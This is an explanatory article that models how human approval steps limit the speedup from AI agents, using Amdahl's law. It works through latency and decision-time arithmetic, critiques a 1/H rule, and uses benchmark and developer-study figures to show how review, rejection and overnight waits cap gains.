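# Human approval steps as a limit on how much AI agents speed up work: an Amdahl's-law model

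## What an approval step is and what Amdahl's law says

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, editing files, sending messages or operating other software. People who deploy agents often want to approve certain actions first, mostly ones that are costly or hard to undo. At each of these approval steps, the agent stops work on the task until it gets an answer. Agents can work much faster than people, so these stops can take up most of the time between giving an agent a task and getting the result. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit in computer engineering. It goes back to a 1967 argument about computers with many processors, and it gives the most that a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster.

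### One approval from start to finish

In an invented example, a developer asks a coding agent at 14:06 to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page and release the fix. The agent reads the code, edits three files and runs the test suite, and by 14:10 all the tests pass. It then stops to ask for approval before running the deployment, the command that makes the new version live for customers.

Whether a real agent would stop there depends on its settings. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has policies that range from asking before any command outside a trusted set to never asking. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask before most edits and commands by default. It now starts in auto mode, in which a second AI model checks actions in the person's place and by default blocks deployments to live systems. A developer who wants to decide personally can write an "ask" rule for the deployment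 command, which triggers a prompt even in auto mode. Typing "wait until I review before deploying" also works, but less reliably, because the software can drop the instruction when it condenses a long conversation.

At 14:10 the developer sees an approval request. According to Anthropic, the prompt in Claude Code shows the command and a short description, and the developer can answer yes, no, or yes to this and similar commands in future.

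The developer is in a meeting and first looks at the request at 14:32. The 22-minute wait is the response latency, written a. Software can send a notification to a phone or a chat channel, but it can't make anyone look at it. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets a request stay open indefinitely, and a program that can't reasonably keep running that long can shut down and resume the saved session later.

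From 14:32 to 14:38 the developer reads the changed lines, glances at the test results and approves the fix. These six minutes are the decision time, d. The agent then resumes, and the fix is live at 14:40. Resuming takes almost no time, so the wait for this approval is w = a + d, or 28 minutes. The agent worked for six of the 34 minutes and was idle for the rest.

The same sequence appears across the industry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes its general form, in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. Some platforms also let the person edit the proposed action, including LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. For timing, an edit counts as a slower approval, so it adds to d. A rejection can add more time because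 rework may follow, and w does not include that time.

Approval steps can also exist outside the agent. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a team can name up to six people or groups as required reviewers for a deployment, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*. One of them has to approve the deployment job before it proceeds, and the team can bar whoever started the job from approving it. If nobody responds within 30 days, the job fails, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. A team that uses both this review and the agent's own approval prompt has to wait for two approvals per release, possibly from different people.

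### Questions, interruptions and later reviews

A blocking approval is a point where the agent stops all work on a task until a person says yes or no. Several other things look similar but affect the task's duration differently.

A clarifying question stops the agent as completely as an approval step does. Anthropic's toolkit handles both with the same mechanism, which pauses execution until the answer arrives. An agent requests approval when it has a specific action ready and needs a person's consent, but asks a question when it lacks information, such as which of two databases to use. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software designed around agents, draws a similar distinction between human input that an action's consequences call for and human input that resolves ambiguity.

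This matters for any forecast because a more capable agent, or a better-written instruction, should leave fewer questions to ask, while a rule that requires approval for every deployment applies however sure the agent is. Mathews (2026), in *Amdahl's law for AI agents*, combines approvals, questions, review cycles and matters of taste into one human share of the workflow, H, and caps the speedup at 1/H. Mathews does expect better models to reduce clarification and checking, while taste and novel decisions mostly remain. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, builds a related model on the share of a task's decisions that the agent's prior knowledge doesn't cover. Neither quantity is the same as time spent waiting for approval, since a routine deployment may need almost no judgment and still wait half an hour for someone to approve it.

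An interruption happens when a person sees a running agent going wrong and cancels or redirects it. The agent doesn't wait for permission, so a task that nobody interrupts loses no time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Claude most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and in 11% of cases it stopped to get approval or confirmation before acting. The 11% figure covers only stops that Claude initiated and seems to leave out the prompts that permission settings force, so it isn't the share of approvals among all pauses.

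A developer can also review the work after it is finished. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent edits files freely and the developer reads the changes afterwards. This review doesn't delay the editing, but it may delay the release. If nothing goes live until the developer has read the changes, the review is a blocking approval for the larger task of shipping the fix. Whether the review is blocking therefore depends on where the task ends. If the developer only wanted edited files, the task was complete when the agent finished at 14:10.

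### The law and where it comes from

*Amdahl's law and agentic coding*, a blog post by evnm, gives a kitchen example. Chopping vegetables takes 15 minutes and roasting them takes 45. Using pre-cut vegetables reduces preparation to one minute, making it fifteen times faster, but the total time falls only from 60 minutes to 46. The speedup is the old elapsed time divided by the new one, here 60/46, or 1.30. Even with no preparation, it would be only 60/45, or 1.33.

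The general version needs two quantities. The serial fraction, f, is the share of the original running time that nothing accelerates; in the kitchen it is 45/60, or 0.75. ("Serial" comes from parallel computing, where the stubborn part consists of steps that have to run one after another.) N is the factor by which everything else gets faster. The derivation takes three lines:

1. Call the original running time 1. It consists of a part f and a part 1 − f.
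2. After the improvement the first part still takes f, the second takes (1 − f)/N, and the new running time is f + (1 − f)/N.
3. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speedup, S = 1/(f + (1 − f)/N).

As N grows, the term (1 − f)/N shrinks toward zero, and S climbs toward 1/f without ever getting there.

Suppose f is 10% and the original job takes 100 minutes, so 10 minutes are fixed and 90 can shrink. At N = 10 the job takes 10 + 9 = 19 minutes, a speedup of 5.3. At N = 100 it takes 10.9 minutes, a speedup of 9.2. At N = 1,000 the speedup is 9.9, and it stays below 10 however large N gets. Raising N from 10 to 100 saves about eight minutes, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 saves less than one. Halving the fixed part at N = 100 saves five minutes. The job then takes 5.9 minutes, a speedup of 16.9.

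Gene Amdahl, then a computer designer at IBM, made the argument at a conference in Atlantic City in April 1967, against people who thought the future lay in machines with many processors. Amdahl (1967) reported that about 40% of the instructions executed in production runs were for "data management housekeeping", and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. He thought a special-purpose system might halve the share, but that cutting it to a third was highly improbable. Since the housekeeping appeared to be sequential, he concluded that it alone would limit any parallel machine to between five and seven times the sequential rate. The formula 1/f gives roughly the same range. Half of 40% is 20%, which gives a limit of 5, and a third of 40% is about 13%, which gives a limit of 7.5.

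The famous formula isn't in the paper, which has no equations. According to HPCwire's *Gene Amdahl A Personal Tribute* (2015), it was on the slides, where Amdahl presented it as the standard engineering formula for a fixed-size process that runs at two speeds. On the slides, he estimated that the operating system would take 25 to 45 percent of processor time on a machine like the ILLIAC IV, and concluded that its 64 processors would give only a two-fold to four-fold speedup. The formula gives 3.8 and 2.2 for those two shares. Three years later, Willis Ware used the algebra in a RAND Corporation report and called it "Amdahl's law". Amdahl restated the original formula in a career retrospective (Amdahl 2013).

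The derivation requires only that one part of the work gets faster and another doesn't, whatever the reason. *Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era* (Hill and Marty, 2007) states the law for speeding up any fraction of a computation by any factor, and treats added processors as the special case Amdahl had in mind. (Its f is the fraction that gets faster, as in many textbooks, whereas f here is the fraction that doesn't.) The algebra also applies to kitchens and AI agents, but the 40% figure doesn't, so anyone who applies the law elsewhere has to find their own f. Amdahl told the writer of the HPCwire tribute that the argument was never meant for machines whose processors have their own memory and run separate streams of instructions.

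### What the law takes for granted

As arithmetic the formula is beyond dispute. It can still fit a real process badly, because it assumes several things about that process.

S compares two ways of doing the same task. Gustafson (1988) attacked the assumption of a fixed task in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, arguing that people with bigger machines take on bigger problems.

Amdahl's law assumes that the serial part takes the same time however much the rest speeds up. In the example above, the 10 fixed minutes are still 10 minutes at N = 1,000. If whatever speeds up the rest also shortens those 10 minutes, 1/f is no longer the limit on the overall speedup.

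The second line of the derivation adds the two parts because they never run at the same time. If they could overlap completely, the job would take only as long as the longer part. With 10 fixed minutes and 90 that can shrink, a ninefold acceleration would then be enough to bring the full speedup of 10. Overlap leaves the maximum speedup at 1/f but lets the process reach it with much less acceleration. Amdahl allowed for overlap when he said that the limit of five to seven times would hold even with a separate processor for the housekeeping.

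Hill and Marty point out that Amdahl also made the simplifying assumptions that the parallel part is infinitely divisible and that splitting work among processors and combining the results takes no time.

### Notation for agents and approvals

The human share of the total time changes whenever the agent's speed does, so hours are safer to use than percentages. Mathews describes a person who spends 30 minutes reviewing an agent's output. The review is 20% of the total time if the agent took two hours to produce the output, and 98% if it took 30 seconds. A cap of 1/H therefore has the same meaning as in Amdahl's law only when H is measured on the process before it was sped up. The table gives the symbols, with values based on the checkout example and the further invented assumption that a skilled developer working alone would have needed two hours.

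| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Checkout example |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | Work | Size of the task, in hours a skilled person would need to do it alone | 2 hours |
| r | Agent speed | Hours of such work the agent completes per hour of running | 20 |
| m | Check-in interval | Hours of work between one approval and the next | 2 hours |
| n | Number of approvals | Blocking approvals in the task; L/m when the interval is fixed | 1 |
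| a | Response latency | Time from the request until the person begins to look at it | 22 minutes |
| d | Decision time | Time the person spends reading, judging and answering | 6 minutes |
| w | Wait per approval | a + d | 28 minutes |

For an agent, the speedup S is the time a person alone would need divided by the elapsed time with the agent and its approvals. In the example, S is 120 minutes divided by 34 minutes, or about 3.5. If the agent had not had to wait for anyone, it would have finished in six minutes, a speedup of 20.

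Readers are most likely to misread m, which is an amount of work, not clock time. An agent gets through two hours of work in six minutes at r = 20 and in 36 seconds at r = 200. A faster agent reaches its next approval sooner but waits just as long for it, so its speedup can't exceed m/w, however large r becomes.

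## The speedup of an agent that waits for approval, and its ceiling

The limit of m/w comes from adding up the hours an agent works and the hours it waits. At speed r, the agent gets through L hours of work in L/r hours of running. If the task contains n approvals and each costs w hours, the waits add another n·w. The agent does nothing on the task while it waits, so the elapsed time is the sum of the two:

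T = L/r + n·w

Only the first term depends on the agent. A faster agent shrinks L/r toward zero and leaves n·w as it was.

### A week's work with 20 approvals

Suppose a task would take a skilled person 40 hours alone, and the agent has to stop for approval after every two hours' worth of work. That makes 40/2 = 20 approvals. Each time, the person takes 12 minutes to get to the request and three minutes to decide, so w is 15 minutes, or 0.25 hours. (All of these numbers are illustrative.)

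The 20 waits take five hours in total. At r = 10 the agent runs for four hours, so the task takes nine hours and the speedup S is 40/9, or 4.4. At r = 100 the agent runs for only 24 minutes, but the task still takes 5.4 hours and S is 7.4. At r = 1,000 the agent would run for less than two and a half minutes, but it would finish only about 22 minutes sooner than at r = 100, and S would be 7.9. The waits take five hours however fast the agent is, so S stays below 40/5 = 8.

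With n = L/m, the length of the task drops out of the formula:

S = L/T = L/(L/r + L·w/m) = 1/(1/r + w/m)

As r grows, 1/r approaches zero and S approaches its ceiling, m/w. Each approval covers two hours' worth of work and takes a quarter of an hour, so even an instantaneous agent can't average more than eight hours of work per hour on the clock. A task twice as long needs twice as many approvals and takes twice as long, so its speedup is the same. This holds only while approvals come at a fixed interval. Other ways of counting them, such as one approval per task, give different results.

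The w in the formula is a mean, so even one long wait can raise it a lot. Suppose 19 of the 20 requests are answered in 15 minutes, but one arrives at 18:00, after the person has gone home, and isn't answered until 09:00 the next day. The waits now total 19.75 hours instead of five, and the ceiling falls from 8 to about 2. The median wait is still 15 minutes, so a ceiling estimated from the median would be about four times too high.

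### Faster agents or shorter waits

If the agent gets 1% faster, its running time falls by about 1%, so the speedup S rises by about 1% times the share of elapsed time the agent spends running. That share, (L/r)/T, is the elasticity of S with respect to r. At r = 10 the agent runs for four of the nine hours, so a 1% faster agent raises the speedup by about 0.44%. At r = 100 it runs for 0.4 of 5.4 hours, and the same improvement raises the speedup by about 0.07%.

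The return on slightly shorter waits equals the remaining share of elapsed time, which is spent waiting: 56% in the slower case and 93% in the faster one. The two returns are equal when the agent spends half its time waiting, which happens when r equals the ceiling, here 8. At that speed S is 4, half the ceiling. Reaching 90% of the ceiling requires r = 72, and reaching 99% requires r = 792.

Larger changes need the full formula:

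| Change to the example | S at r = 10 | S at r = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 7.4 | 8 |
| Agent twice as fast | 5.7 | 7.7 | 8 |
| Decision time halved, to 1.5 minutes | 4.7 | 8.2 | 8.9 |
| Check-in interval doubled, to 4 hours of work | 6.2 | 13.8 | 16 |
| Latency cut from 12 minutes to 2 | 7.1 | 19.4 | 24 |

Cutting latency from 12 minutes to two triples the ceiling, because each approval then takes five minutes instead of 15, and the person can still spend three minutes on every decision. Speeding up the decision does little, because it takes only three of the 15 minutes. Someone who responds to every request within two minutes is more or less on call, and the formula doesn't account for that.

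A blog post, *the human is the new bottleneck*, makes a similar point about design and exploration work, where an agent needs a decision every couple of minutes. It says that agents made twice as fast "just reach your desk twice as often", which overstates the effect for a single agent that waits for its answers. At r = 10, a request arrives every 27 minutes (12 minutes of running and 15 of waiting), and doubling the agent's speed shortens that interval to 21 minutes. At r = 100, the interval shortens from 16.2 minutes to 15.6. Only the time between the person's answer and the agent's next request halves. The number of requests per day comes close to doubling only if the agent spends very little of its time waiting.

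### Compared with the same agent running without approvals

The speedup compares the agent with a person. The waiting cost ratio compares it with the same agent running without approvals. It is the elapsed time with approvals divided by the elapsed time without them:

T/(L/r) = 1 + r·w/m

At r = 10 the ratio is 2.25, because the task takes nine hours instead of four. At r = 100 it is 13.5, because the task takes 5.4 hours instead of 24 minutes. At r = 1,000 it is 126. The ratio grows linearly with r and has no upper limit, even though S barely increases once r is large.

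Both numbers describe the same five hours of waiting. S levels off once the agent's running time becomes negligible, because the person's 40 hours never change. The waiting cost ratio keeps rising, because the unsupervised agent's time keeps shrinking while the wait stays at five hours. This ratio always equals r/S.

So an agent can finish a week's work in one working day even though approvals make it 13.5 times slower. A firm choosing between the agent and doing the job by hand needs S. A firm whose rival runs the same agent without approvals will care more about the 13.5 ratio, or about the five hours themselves if it matters who delivers first.

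### Mathews's 1/H rule

The best-known way of applying Amdahl's law to agents avoids hours and uses a percentage. This is the 1/H rule that Mathews proposed in February 2026, with H as the human share of the workflow. The rule gives this table:

| Human fraction H | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 30% | 3.3 |
| 20% | 5 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 5% | 20 |

H can change, unlike the serial fraction in a computer program, because better models reduce clarification and checking. Mathews considers novel decisions and matters of taste, such as judging that a correct result feels wrong, "largely irreducible by better models". These would make up most of H once teams have automated the mechanical parts. Liang similarly treats novel decisions as the serial part of the work.

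The argument for this depends on what a team can write down. When a person catches a bug, the team can add an automated test for it, and when a person clears up an ambiguity, the team can add the answer to the specification. Mathews wants every intervention recorded in some such form so that nobody has to repeat it. Taste is the hardest thing to record this way. In his main example, an agent at his company, ElectricSQL, made a protocol change across 67 files and ten programming languages in 20 to 30 minutes. A suite of conformance tests checked the work, and Mathews spent a few minutes on the final review.

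That seems right about tests and specifications, but it doesn't show that better models can't help. A model that had seen enough of one person's past choices might predict the next one quite well, and Mathews offers no data against this. Approval gates also fit neither of his groups, because a rule requiring them stays in force until someone changes it.

Mathews expects H to follow a "sawtooth" rather than fall steadily to zero. A team that builds a conformance suite and gets H down from 40% to 20% takes on a protocol redesign it would never have attempted before, instead of just delivering the same features faster. The redesign brings new strategic decisions that push H back up, and the team then starts encoding those decisions too. The supercomputer users that Gustafson described likewise took on more ambitious work when they got bigger machines. *Amdahl, Gustafson, coding agents, and you*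 (2026) draws a gloomier conclusion from the law of stretched systems, the idea in cognitive systems engineering that people always drive a system to its full capacity. On that view, developers will keep adding agents until coordinating them becomes the limit.

### Speedup over what?

H is a share of the workflow as it runs now, with the agent already in it. In the 40-hour example at r = 10, the waits take five of nine hours, so H is 56% and 1/H is 1.8. An infinitely fast agent would cut the nine hours to five, a speedup of 1.8. The rule therefore gives the correct limit on further gains, but that limit is far too low for gains over a person working alone. A manager who read it that way would conclude that agents could never make the team twice as fast, when they had already made it more than four times as fast.

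The two limits are easy to reconcile. S is L/T, and H is n·w/T, so dividing one by the other gives

S × 1/H = L/(n·w) = m/w

The speedup already achieved, S, multiplied by the gain still available, 1/H, always equals the ceiling, which is 8 here. At r = 10, the product is 4.4 × 1.8 ≈ 8. At r = 100, S is 7.4 and H is 93%, so 1/H is only 1.08 and the product is 7.4 × 1.08 ≈ 8.

In Mathews's example of a 30-minute review, both agents have the same ceiling on speedup over unaided work. 1/H is not that ceiling, since it falls from 5 with the two-hour agent to 1.02 with the 30-second agent. Suppose a person would take 20 hours to do the research alone (an added assumption). The ceiling is then 40, because 20 hours of work needs half an hour of review. The slower agent and its review take 2.5 hours, a speedup of 8, and multiplying by 1/H gives 8 × 5 = 40. The faster agent and its review take 30.5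 minutes, a speedup of 39.3, and multiplying by the exact value of 1/H, 30.5/30, also gives 40.

Mathews notices that H "feels like it's growing" as agents speed up while the review time stays the same. He also says the ceilings hold "at any given moment", which fits reading 1/H as a limit on further gains. But he states the rule as a bound on the speedup from AI agents without naming a baseline, so a reader could easily assume the baseline is a person working without agents.

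The same confusion arose in parallel computing. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* (Shi, 1996) works through a program that spends 60% of its time on serial steps when it runs on ten processors. If that run takes ten seconds, six are serial and four are parallel, so one processor would need 6 + 4 × 10 = 46 seconds, and the speedup is 4.6. Putting 60% into Amdahl's formula gives only 1.6, because the formula requires the serial share of the one-processor time, which is 6/46, or 13%. Shi found the same mistake in Gustafson's paper and recommended using times instead of percentages.

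That is good advice for anyone tracking H, because H can rise even if the human side hasn't got worse. Suppose the team in the 40-hour example writes better tests and needs only 10 approvals instead of 20. At r = 10, the waits fall to 2.5 hours and H falls from 56% to 38%. If a new model then raises r to 100, H jumps to 86%. On a chart this looks like one of Mathews's teeth, but the team hasn't taken on harder work. It needs half as many approvals as it did at the start, and its speedup has risen from 4.4 to 13.8.

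The drop in H from 40% to 20% needs similar care, because cutting human time also shortens the whole workflow. In a ten-hour workflow with four human hours and six agent hours, human time must fall to 1.5 hours for H to reach 20% if agent time stays the same. The workflow then takes 7.5 hours, so the team is about 1.3 times as fast as before. The table's figure of 5 is the further speedup an infinitely fast agent would give, measured from those 7.5 hours. Measured from the original ten hours, the limit is 10/1.5, or about 6.7.

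H is likely to be high wherever agents are fast. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that human attention has become the bottleneck for agent output at the company. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that waits for human input account for 80% of delays in Claude sessions. Neither finding measures how much agents speed up the work.

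A share of the workflow does limit the gain over unaided work if it is measured in the unaided workflow. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, an essay on hardware design, Wang (2026) considers a stage that takes up 20% of a project. Making that stage 20 times faster speeds up the project by a factor of 1.235, and making it instantaneous would give 1.25. The other 80% of the original work stays the same, as in Amdahl's law. Wang adds that real workflows are not strictly serial. Mathews's table works the same way if H is the share of a person's own working time spent on decisions they will keep making at the same pace.

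### Time that delegation adds

Approvals usually add time to the original task rather than taking up a share of it. A person who does the 40-hour job alone doesn't stop 20 times to ask for permission. The five hours of waiting exist only because someone else, in this case an agent, is doing the work.

In Amdahl's formula, 1/(f + (1 − f)/N), the two shares of the work add up to 1, so the speedup is exactly 1 at N = 1. In the agent's formula, 1/(1/r + w/m), the agent does all of the work and the wait adds w/m. An agent that works exactly as fast as a person (r = 1) therefore needs 45 hours for the 40-hour job, a speedup of 0.89. To break even, it must work at least m/(m − w) times as fast as a person, or 1.14 times in the example.

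A job can include both work that the person keeps and waits for approval. Suppose the person insists on making decisions that take two of the 40 hours, at the usual pace, and the 20 approvals still add 5 hours of waiting. However fast the agent is, the job takes at least 2 + 5 = 7 hours, so the ceiling is 40/7, or about 5.7. The ceiling would be 20 with the decisions alone and 8 with the approvals alone. In general, if a share h of the original work stays with the person, the ceiling is 1/(h + w/m).

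Some approvals would have been needed even without the agent. For example, many companies require a second person to review code before release, whoever wrote it, so a fair comparison includes the time a human worker would also spend waiting. If all 20 approvals applied to human work too, the job would take 45 hours without the agent, and the ceiling would be 45/5 = 9. Amdahl's law then applies exactly, with f = 5/45. Perhaps more often, human work would need one review at the end while the agent needs 20, which puts the ceiling at 40.25/5, just above 8.

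Waiting for approval adds to the time a job takes, and it can add more than the agent saves. When w exceeds m, the ceiling is below 1, so no agent, however fast, can finish sooner than a person working alone. Suppose the agent in the example has to ask after every ten minutes' worth of work, as it might if it needed permission for each command. The job then contains 240 approvals. At 15 minutes each, they take 60 hours, so even an instantaneous agent would finish later than a person who did the work in 40. Delegating would still save the person labour, since they would spend 12 hours on decisions instead of 40 on the work.

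*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work, and a grader needed 109 minutes to assess a model's version. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, produced its version in about 4.5 minutes, some 90 times faster than the expert. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) combines these figures into a ceiling. If an expert reviews every output and accepts all of them, the speedup is 404/(4.5 + 109), or 3.56, and an instantaneous model would raise it only to 404/109, or 3.7.

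This is the basic model with one approval, m = 404 minutes and w = 109 minutes. The waiting cost ratio is about 25. These figures assume that the reviewer starts at once. If each draft sat for an hour before review, w would be 169 minutes and the ceiling would drop to 2.4. But 109 minutes may be too long for an ordinary review, because the graders were comparing two or more versions of the same work.

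Lijo derives the ceiling from a general rule that the speedup is at most the unaided time divided by the time a worker spends specifying the task, waiting for the model and checking the result. The person does this waiting, not the agent, and it disappears if the model is instantaneous. The rule correctly uses a person working alone as the baseline, and it holds however good the model is. For GDPval, the ceiling rises only if review gets faster.

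Rejected drafts lower the speedup further. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the expert accepts a draft only if it beats the human version, which happened 39% of the time for GPT-5 and 12.5% of the time for the older GPT-4o. If the expert requests new drafts until one is accepted, the speedup is 1.39 with GPT-5 and 0.46 with GPT-4o. The expert therefore works at less than half their unaided speed with GPT-4o, even though it produced a draft 327 times faster than the expert. GPT-4o needed eight drafts on average, so each 109-minute review yielded only about 50 minutes' worth of accepted work, which is a case of m below w.

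Both models are well out of date. Patwardhan and colleagues say the calculation underestimates the speedup, because in practice the expert would improve the prompt after each failure and get quicker at reviewing. The speedups are also calculated, and nobody timed experts working this way.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, timed 16 experienced open-source developers and found that tasks took about 19% longer when the developers were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. Lijo reproduced that figure from the public data. The 19% covers everything the developers did on a task, not just waiting and checking. In METR's follow-up later that year, returning developers took 18% less time with AI, but there were only nine of them, and METR warned that the choice of participants and tasks may have skewed the result.

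## How task length changes the result

In the basic model, task length cancels out because a job twice as long needs twice as many approvals. The rule for when an agent has to stop determines whether longer tasks push it toward its ceiling. Many people would expect them to, on the assumption that a larger share of a longer task is spent waiting.

For any number of approvals, the speedup is

S = 1/(1/r + n·w/L)

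and the ceiling is L/(n·w). The ratio n·w/L is the number of hours spent waiting per hour of work. If it shrinks as tasks get longer, S rises toward r. If it stays the same, length makes no difference, and if it keeps growing, S falls toward zero.

### What sets the number of approvals

The table compares four rules for an agent with r = 100. Each wait is 15 minutes (12 of latency and 3 of decision time), except in the last row, where decisions get longer as the job goes on. All the numbers are illustrative.

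| When the agent stops | S at L = 3 hours | S at L = 40 hours | S at L = 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice per task | 5.7 | 44 | 89 |
| After every 2 hours of work | 11 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| After every half hour of running | 100 | 100 | 67 |
| After every 2 hours of work, with everything so far rechecked | 11 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

A team that approves the plan and then the release needs half an hour per task for the two approvals, whatever the size of the job. The agent runs for 24 minutes on a 40-hour job and for four hours on a 400-hour one, so approvals take up a smaller share of the total time on the longer job. The maximum speedup that the approvals allow also rises, from 80 times to 800 times. A job that would take a person half an hour takes slightly longer with the agent, because the approvals alone take half an hour.

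With an approval after every two hours of work, a job shorter than two hours has none, so S is 100. At two hours S drops to 7.4, because the agent runs for 72 seconds and then waits 15 minutes. S climbs back to 11 at three hours, since the third hour of work adds only 36 seconds, and drops to 7.4 again at four. These swings shrink as jobs get longer, and by 40 hours S stays between 7.4 and 7.8. Longer tasks therefore bring the speedup down toward 7.4, and only a faster agent would raise that limit toward the ceiling of 8.

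Liang gives a reason to expect a fixed interval between checks. If each step of a task succeeds with probability p, a run of k steps succeeds with probability p^k. To keep that probability above a target R, a person has to check every log R/log p steps. For p = 99% and R = 80%, that means every 22 steps, or four checks in a 100-step task and 45 in a 1,000-step one. The interval depends on the agent's reliability and the person's tolerance for error, so it might grow as agents improve, but it doesn't depend on task length.

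Liang also simulated tasks of 10 to 5,000 decisions and found that human effort grew almost exactly in proportion to length. This result follows from the model's assumption that every decision takes the same human effort, so it isn't independent evidence, and Liang calls it "essentially bookkeeping". The exception Liang takes most seriously is an agent that learns what the person wants during the task. Such an agent might need approval after one hour of work, then after two, four, eight and so on. S would be 21 at 40 hours and 64 at 400, rising toward r as it does with a fixed number of approvals. In March 2026 Liang knew of no system that learned this way.

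If checks are scheduled by the agent's running time, the speedup has no ceiling. With a 15-minute wait after every half hour of running, elapsed time is 1.5 times running time on any long job, so S = r/(1 + w/0.5), which is 67 at r = 100 and doubles when r doubles. The 40-hour job finishes in 24 minutes at r = 100, before the first check. But a faster agent does more between checks. Each approval covers 50 hours' worth of work at r = 100 and 500 hours' worth at r = 1,000, which a person is unlikely to judge in three minutes.

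Real tasks mix these rules, and length alone doesn't determine how often a person gets involved. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) compared how people used its different products to write blog posts and articles. The median conversation in its chat and office-work products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Rounds of conversation aren't approvals, but the number of human turns differed widely between products for similar requests.

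### Review that grows with the output

The first three rules assume that a decision takes three minutes, however much work it covers. That may be fair when a person is approving or rejecting one command, but it is a poor assumption when they have to read what the agent has produced.

Let c be the hours of review needed per hour of work. A task of L hours then needs c·L hours of review, so a 40-hour task takes as long to review in one batch as in 20 two-hour batches. If the person starts each review immediately, the speedup is S = 1/(1/r + c), with a ceiling of 1/c however the checks are spaced. For example, three minutes of review for every two hours of work gives c = 0.025 and a ceiling of 40.

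Total latency does depend on how far apart the check-ins are, because each request adds its own delay. Including latency changes the ceiling to 1/(c + a/m), which is 8 in the example, as before. If the check-in interval doubles to four hours of work, each decision takes six minutes instead of three, and the ceiling rises only to 13.3, not to 16 as in the basic model. A single review at the end of the 40-hour job would raise it to 33, but it can't exceed 40 however rare the checks are.

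On the GDPval tasks, c is 109/404, or 0.27. Rejected work can raise it much higher. In one scenario from Patwardhan and colleagues, the expert reviews a single draft and redoes the whole task by hand if it falls short, as 61% of GPT-5's drafts do. That adds 0.61 hours of human work per hour of task, so c is effectively 0.88 and the ceiling is 1.14. GPT-5's speedup is 1.12. Lijo points out that this speedup depends mostly on how long fixing a failed draft is assumed to take. If every failure needed only a trivial fix, the speedup would be 3.56, and the data don't show where it lies between 1.12 and 3.56.

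Liang argues for a constant c because longer tasks produce more output and any meaningful check has to inspect some fraction of it. The main exception Liang names is work that a machine can check, such as code with a good test suite. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) gives the argument some indirect support. The number of comments and reviews on agents' pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) tracked the size of the requests more closely than time to merge did in earlier research. We would expect this if decision time grows with the amount of work and latency doesn't, although counting comments is a crude way to measure reading.

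But output length alone doesn't determine c. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a paper on research with AI, argues that evaluation time depends on how novel the contribution is, what evidence is available, how expert the researcher is and how much depends on the result. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues studied 802 developers at a software company. Pull requests labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same developers. That interval includes waiting as well as reading, and the comparison is correlational, but it suggests that changes of equal length can need different amounts of attention.

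People can also read less of the work. At the same company, the number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review took over much of the reviewing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts this more generally, because economic pressure favours deploying unverified work over slowing down to check it. In the model, c falls and the ceiling rises, but part of the gain comes from checking less.

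Review time can also grow faster than the output. Suppose that at every approval in the 40-hour job the person has to recheck everything done so far. The first decision takes three minutes, the second six and the twentieth an hour, for a total of 10.5 hours. With four hours of latency and 24 minutes of running, the job takes 14.9 hours, and S is 2.7. Because review time grows roughly with the square of the job's length, S falls toward zero as jobs get longer. At about 140 hours of work the agent is no faster than a person, and a 400-hour job takes more than 1,000 hours. A single review at the end of the 40-hour job would take one hour instead of 10.5, and S would be 25.

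How much rechecking a change requires is an open question in hardware design, which Wang calls "revalidation locality". The size of an edit is a poor guide, because a one-line change to a signal that feeds many parts of a chip can alter the timing across a large area, and a long rewrite can leave a proven interface intact. Wang proposes a conservative rule of rechecking everything that depends on the changed part, directly or indirectly.

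Total review stays roughly proportional to task length if each change reopens a limited amount of earlier work. But if each change reopens a fixed share of all the work so far, even a small one, the squared term eventually makes up most of the review. With a share of 10%, S would be 6.3 at 40 hours and 2.6 at 400. In hardware design, software tools do much of the rechecking, and d should include only the part that a person has to judge.

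### Nights and weekends

The 40-hour job with 20 approvals takes 5.4 hours at r = 100. If it starts at 09:00, it finishes at 14:24, but if it starts at 13:00, it is unfinished when the person goes home at 17:00. The 16-hour overnight wait then brings the total to 21.4 hours and cuts S from 7.4 to 1.9.

Short jobs rarely run past the end of the approver's day. A two-hour job takes 16 minutes, so if it starts at a random moment in an eight-hour day, it is still open at closing time about 3% of the time. The 40-hour job is still open about two-thirds of the time. At this pace, one person can supervise at most 59 hours' worth of work in a full day, so any longer job has to run overnight, and any job of more than about 296 hours has to run over a weekend. A faster agent barely helps, because at r = 100 it finishes the next two hours' worth of work within 72 seconds and then stops until morning.

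The figure of 1.9 understates the agent's advantage because it counts every hour on the clock for the agent but only working hours for the person. Someone who starts the 40-hour job alone on Monday at 09:00 finishes on Friday at 17:00, 104 hours later. If clock time is used for both, the agent is still 4.9 times as fast. If only office hours count for both, S returns to 7.4. The night has a larger effect on the waiting cost ratio, which rises from 13.5 to 53.5.

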